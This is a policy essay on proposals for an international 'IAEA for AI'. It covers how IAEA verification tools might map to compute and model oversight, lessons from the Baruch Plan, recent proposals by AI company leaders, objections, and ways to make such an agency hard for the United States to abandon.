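Krawec (2026) offers the most detailed comparison of methods in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, but takes no side on whether AI needs its own IAEA. She looked for equivalents, in model development and computing hardware, to 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. She then considered how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it needed international cooperation, who would be willing to use it and how long it would take. In her discussion, she gives one example each of high, medium and low feasibility, but no tally for all 24.

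She rates one tool highly, a database of public information. Twice a day, IAEA software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity. It tags each item by country and subject, and analysts correct the tags. Independent researchers could build a public version for AI without permission from any government or developer.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some governments give the IAEA more information than the rules require, for example about trade in uranium ore concentrate, or report more often. AI developers already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities and risks. They could choose to add incidents of misuse or detailed results from attempts to make the model misbehave.

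The example with a low rating is the inventory, an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a plant. A data centre's operator could submit a similar confidential list of its chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec thinks this makes sense in principle but will not be feasible soon, because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

Many of the IAEA's other tools depend on measuring nuclear material, and software has no equivalent. Peace Research Center Prague makes a similar point and considers computing power the most tangible part of AI to govern.

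Krawec rates how easily each tool could be introduced, not how much it would reveal. A database and voluntary reports would reveal little about a developer who wanted to hide something. A chip inventory is much closer to what is central to IAEA safeguards, but even a perfect one would reveal less than a count of plutonium. Inspectors have reason for alarm if 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing, but they could account for every chip and still not know whether the chips were used to train a dangerous model or to recommend films.

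Other methods could narrow this gap. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect secret data centres or training runs that exceed an agreed amount of computation. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, while others need its government's approval. Krawec suggests studying whether satellite and thermal images can show how a data centre is operating. She also recommends copying the IAEA's practice of comparing what a state declares with what inspectors find and what outside sources report, because a state that cheated would have to keep all three consistent.

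### What the proposals ask of Washington

Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 study of the Baruch Plan offers nine lessons for controlling powerful technologies but does not propose a design for an agency. Some of the lessons are hopeful, such as that proposals that normally sound naive can become official policy, and that people who think mainly in terms of national power may support them. But such support can be cynical and brief, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer policymaking would have saved the plan. They also warn that the plan is a single case, and that it came after the world had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities.

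The most practical lesson for Washington in their account comes from the plan's first step, a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave comparable information. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Moscow had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. An AI plan that began with a list of China's data centres would repeat the mistake, so American negotiators would have to offer something of similar value at the start.

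At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a body like the IAEA. According to Kalak's *Sam Altman called for the creation of an "IAEA for artificial intelligence"* (2026), it would coordinate risk assessment and transparency for powerful AI systems. Washington would have to join the kind of body that Kratsios rejected at the same summit, but the proposal, as reported, was too vague to show what American companies would have to disclose.

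In May, just before Trump met Xi in Beijing, OpenAI suggested an American-led body with China as a member. DigitalToday reports that the company wanted to link CAISI with other countries' AI safety agencies, and that Lehane wanted the US government to require tests before the release of the most powerful models. Much of that network already exists, so the main changes would be a US testing law and Chinese membership. Beijing might not want to join. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the view that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and an American-led AI agency invites the same suspicion.

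Altman went further in a Financial Times article in July, proposing an American-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Of the proposals, this is the closest to Eisenhower's exchange of nuclear help for inspection. It would also be difficult for Washington, which would have to let agreed rules influence who gets American models. Many in Congress had earlier disliked letting the new IAEA help decide who received American uranium.

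Anthropic has concentrated on domestic law. It wrote its June 2026 policy framework mainly for the US federal government (Anthropic, 2026). That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding tests and audits of frontier models, and for government power to block or reverse the release of those that fail, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Congress would have to create that power, which Trump's executive order that month expressly avoided.

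Amodei's international proposal looks more like a supplier club than an IAEA. At a private lunch with G7 leaders on 17 June, he suggested that countries cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, while excluding China. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) attributes this to a single unnamed source who spoke to CNBC. Washington could adopt much of the plan through Pax Silica, but that also excludes China, so buyers could still turn to Chinese suppliers.

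Accascina wants the UN to set up a small evaluation unit, which it could assemble from facilities it already has. Developers voluntarily let the American and British institutes test their models, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. His plan requires no new treaty and little American money. Washington would mainly have to let its companies take part, though it could easily block them on grounds of national security.

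His historical argument is weaker. He writes that Washington and Moscow built the IAEA because they came to prefer "mutual visibility" to "mutual opacity". But the agency's statute let both keep inspectors out of their own programmes, and they later supported inspections mostly to watch other countries. The precedent therefore gives little reason to expect Washington or Beijing to admit UN staff to its leading laboratories.

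### Objections and replies

Private companies develop most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. *Silicon Sovereigns* adds that bodies like the UN are often ill suited to direct participation by companies, and often oppose it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which governments agreed to create in Chicago in 1944, deals with companies indirectly, by setting technical standards that national regulators enforce on airlines and manufacturers. Regroup Playbook recommends ICAO as a model for AI. An AI agency could work the same way, but only where a national regulator has power over developers, and the United States has not given any regulator that power over frontier models.

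Software is also much easier to copy than uranium. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. Supporters can reply that training a frontier model still takes many specialised chips, so inspectors could act before a model exists to copy. This is a good answer for future models, as long as developers do not learn to train dangerous ones with far fewer chips, but it does not address models that people have already downloaded.

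Military and civilian uses are harder to separate for AI than they were for nuclear technology in 1957. To make a bomb from a civilian reactor's plutonium, a government has to remove the material, and inspectors may notice. An army can use an AI model without moving it out of its data centre. Governments could exempt military systems, as the IAEA's founders did, and negotiate about weapons separately. At the UN in September, for example, Austria proposed an agreement on autonomous weapons. But if military systems were exempt, a government could move its riskiest work into an exempt data centre. Zaidi and Dafoe see a deeper problem. A state that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more nuclear weapons, but nobody can yet see a point at which more AI would stop being useful.

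An agency might also be too slow. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within a month. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks some dangerous changes in AI could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, though others may take months. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he suggests that capable AI auditors could help inspectors keep up, but admits that nobody knows how well this would work. These auditors would probably need constant access to a developer's systems, which would make the secrecy problem worse. Both sides would also have to trust the auditing software.

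Finally, the companies may be promoting rules that suit them. Large developers can afford expensive tests more easily than new competitors can, and an American-led body would leave the rules largely to a government they know how to lobby. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*, Tom Wheeler calls the executives' proposal to the G7 "obviously self-serving", but he still wants governments to accept it and add enforcement. That seems right, since reactor makers also stood to gain from Atoms for Peace, and an agency can benefit an industry without being controlled by it. It also helps that the scientists called for independent oversight in their October letter and argued that voluntary commitments are not enough. A proposal deserves more suspicion if it gives the agency no way to rule against the companies that support it.

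### Making an agency hard to abandon

Compulsory dues would be a better basis for funding an AI agency than voluntary pledges. The American pledge linked to the network of AI institutes covered one year and came from an aid agency that no longer exists. But members can fail to pay compulsory dues, as happened at the OPCW in 2026, so an AI agency would also need a reserve. The IAEA had enough money to outlast the American boycott of 1982 and 1983, and a reserve covering a year's spending would give a new agency similar protection.

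Having several large funders would reduce the damage if any one of them left. When a member that pays 25% of the budget leaves, the others must pay a third more to fill the gap, compared with a ninth more when the member pays 10%. The latest American withdrawal from UNESCO, announced in July 2025, did less harm because the American share of the budget was by then only about 8%. But a sponsor that pays less may expect less influence and lose interest sooner, so the founders might instead offer it a seat based on its technical ability, as the IAEA does for its most advanced members.

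Legislation would protect an international AI agency from a change of US president better than an executive order can. Congress could establish CAISI in law, require developers to submit to tests, and forbid a president to leave the international agency without Congress's consent. It passed a similar rule for NATO in 2023, but that rule is still untested.

An international agreement can also survive an American withdrawal if other countries have written it into their own laws. In 2021 governments agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. Congress never enacted it, and Trump withdrew the United States from the deal when he returned to office. But many other countries had already put the tax into their own laws, which an American president cannot repeal, so IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* overstates the damage when it describes the effort as having unravelled.

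The best protection against withdrawal would be a service that members need and cannot easily get elsewhere. The need for such a service is largely why American officials returned to the IAEA in 1983. For AI, the service could be testing whose results many countries accept. Regroup Playbook cites a warning from the International Chamber of Commerce that a patchwork of national AI standards is already raising costs. A developer that could test a model once and sell it in 40 countries would have a strong reason to lobby Washington to remain a member.

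Incident alerts could be another such service. In aviation, pilots and manufacturers report honest mistakes without fear that the reports will be used against them in court, so everyone learns from the mistakes. Poorer countries might want training and computing power more than alerts. Krawec suggests studying the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which gives members nuclear technology and training as long as they meet their safeguards obligations.

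These features would also make an agency harder to create. A government that worries about lock-in will not want a test certificate that its largest companies depend on, or a law that limits its freedom to leave. The IAEA avoided this problem by starting small, and became hard to leave only after the NPT and export rules came to rely on its inspections. An AI agency could begin with incident alerts and shared tests and take on more later. But Kratsios has already warned against this kind of gradual expansion, so American officials would watch for it.
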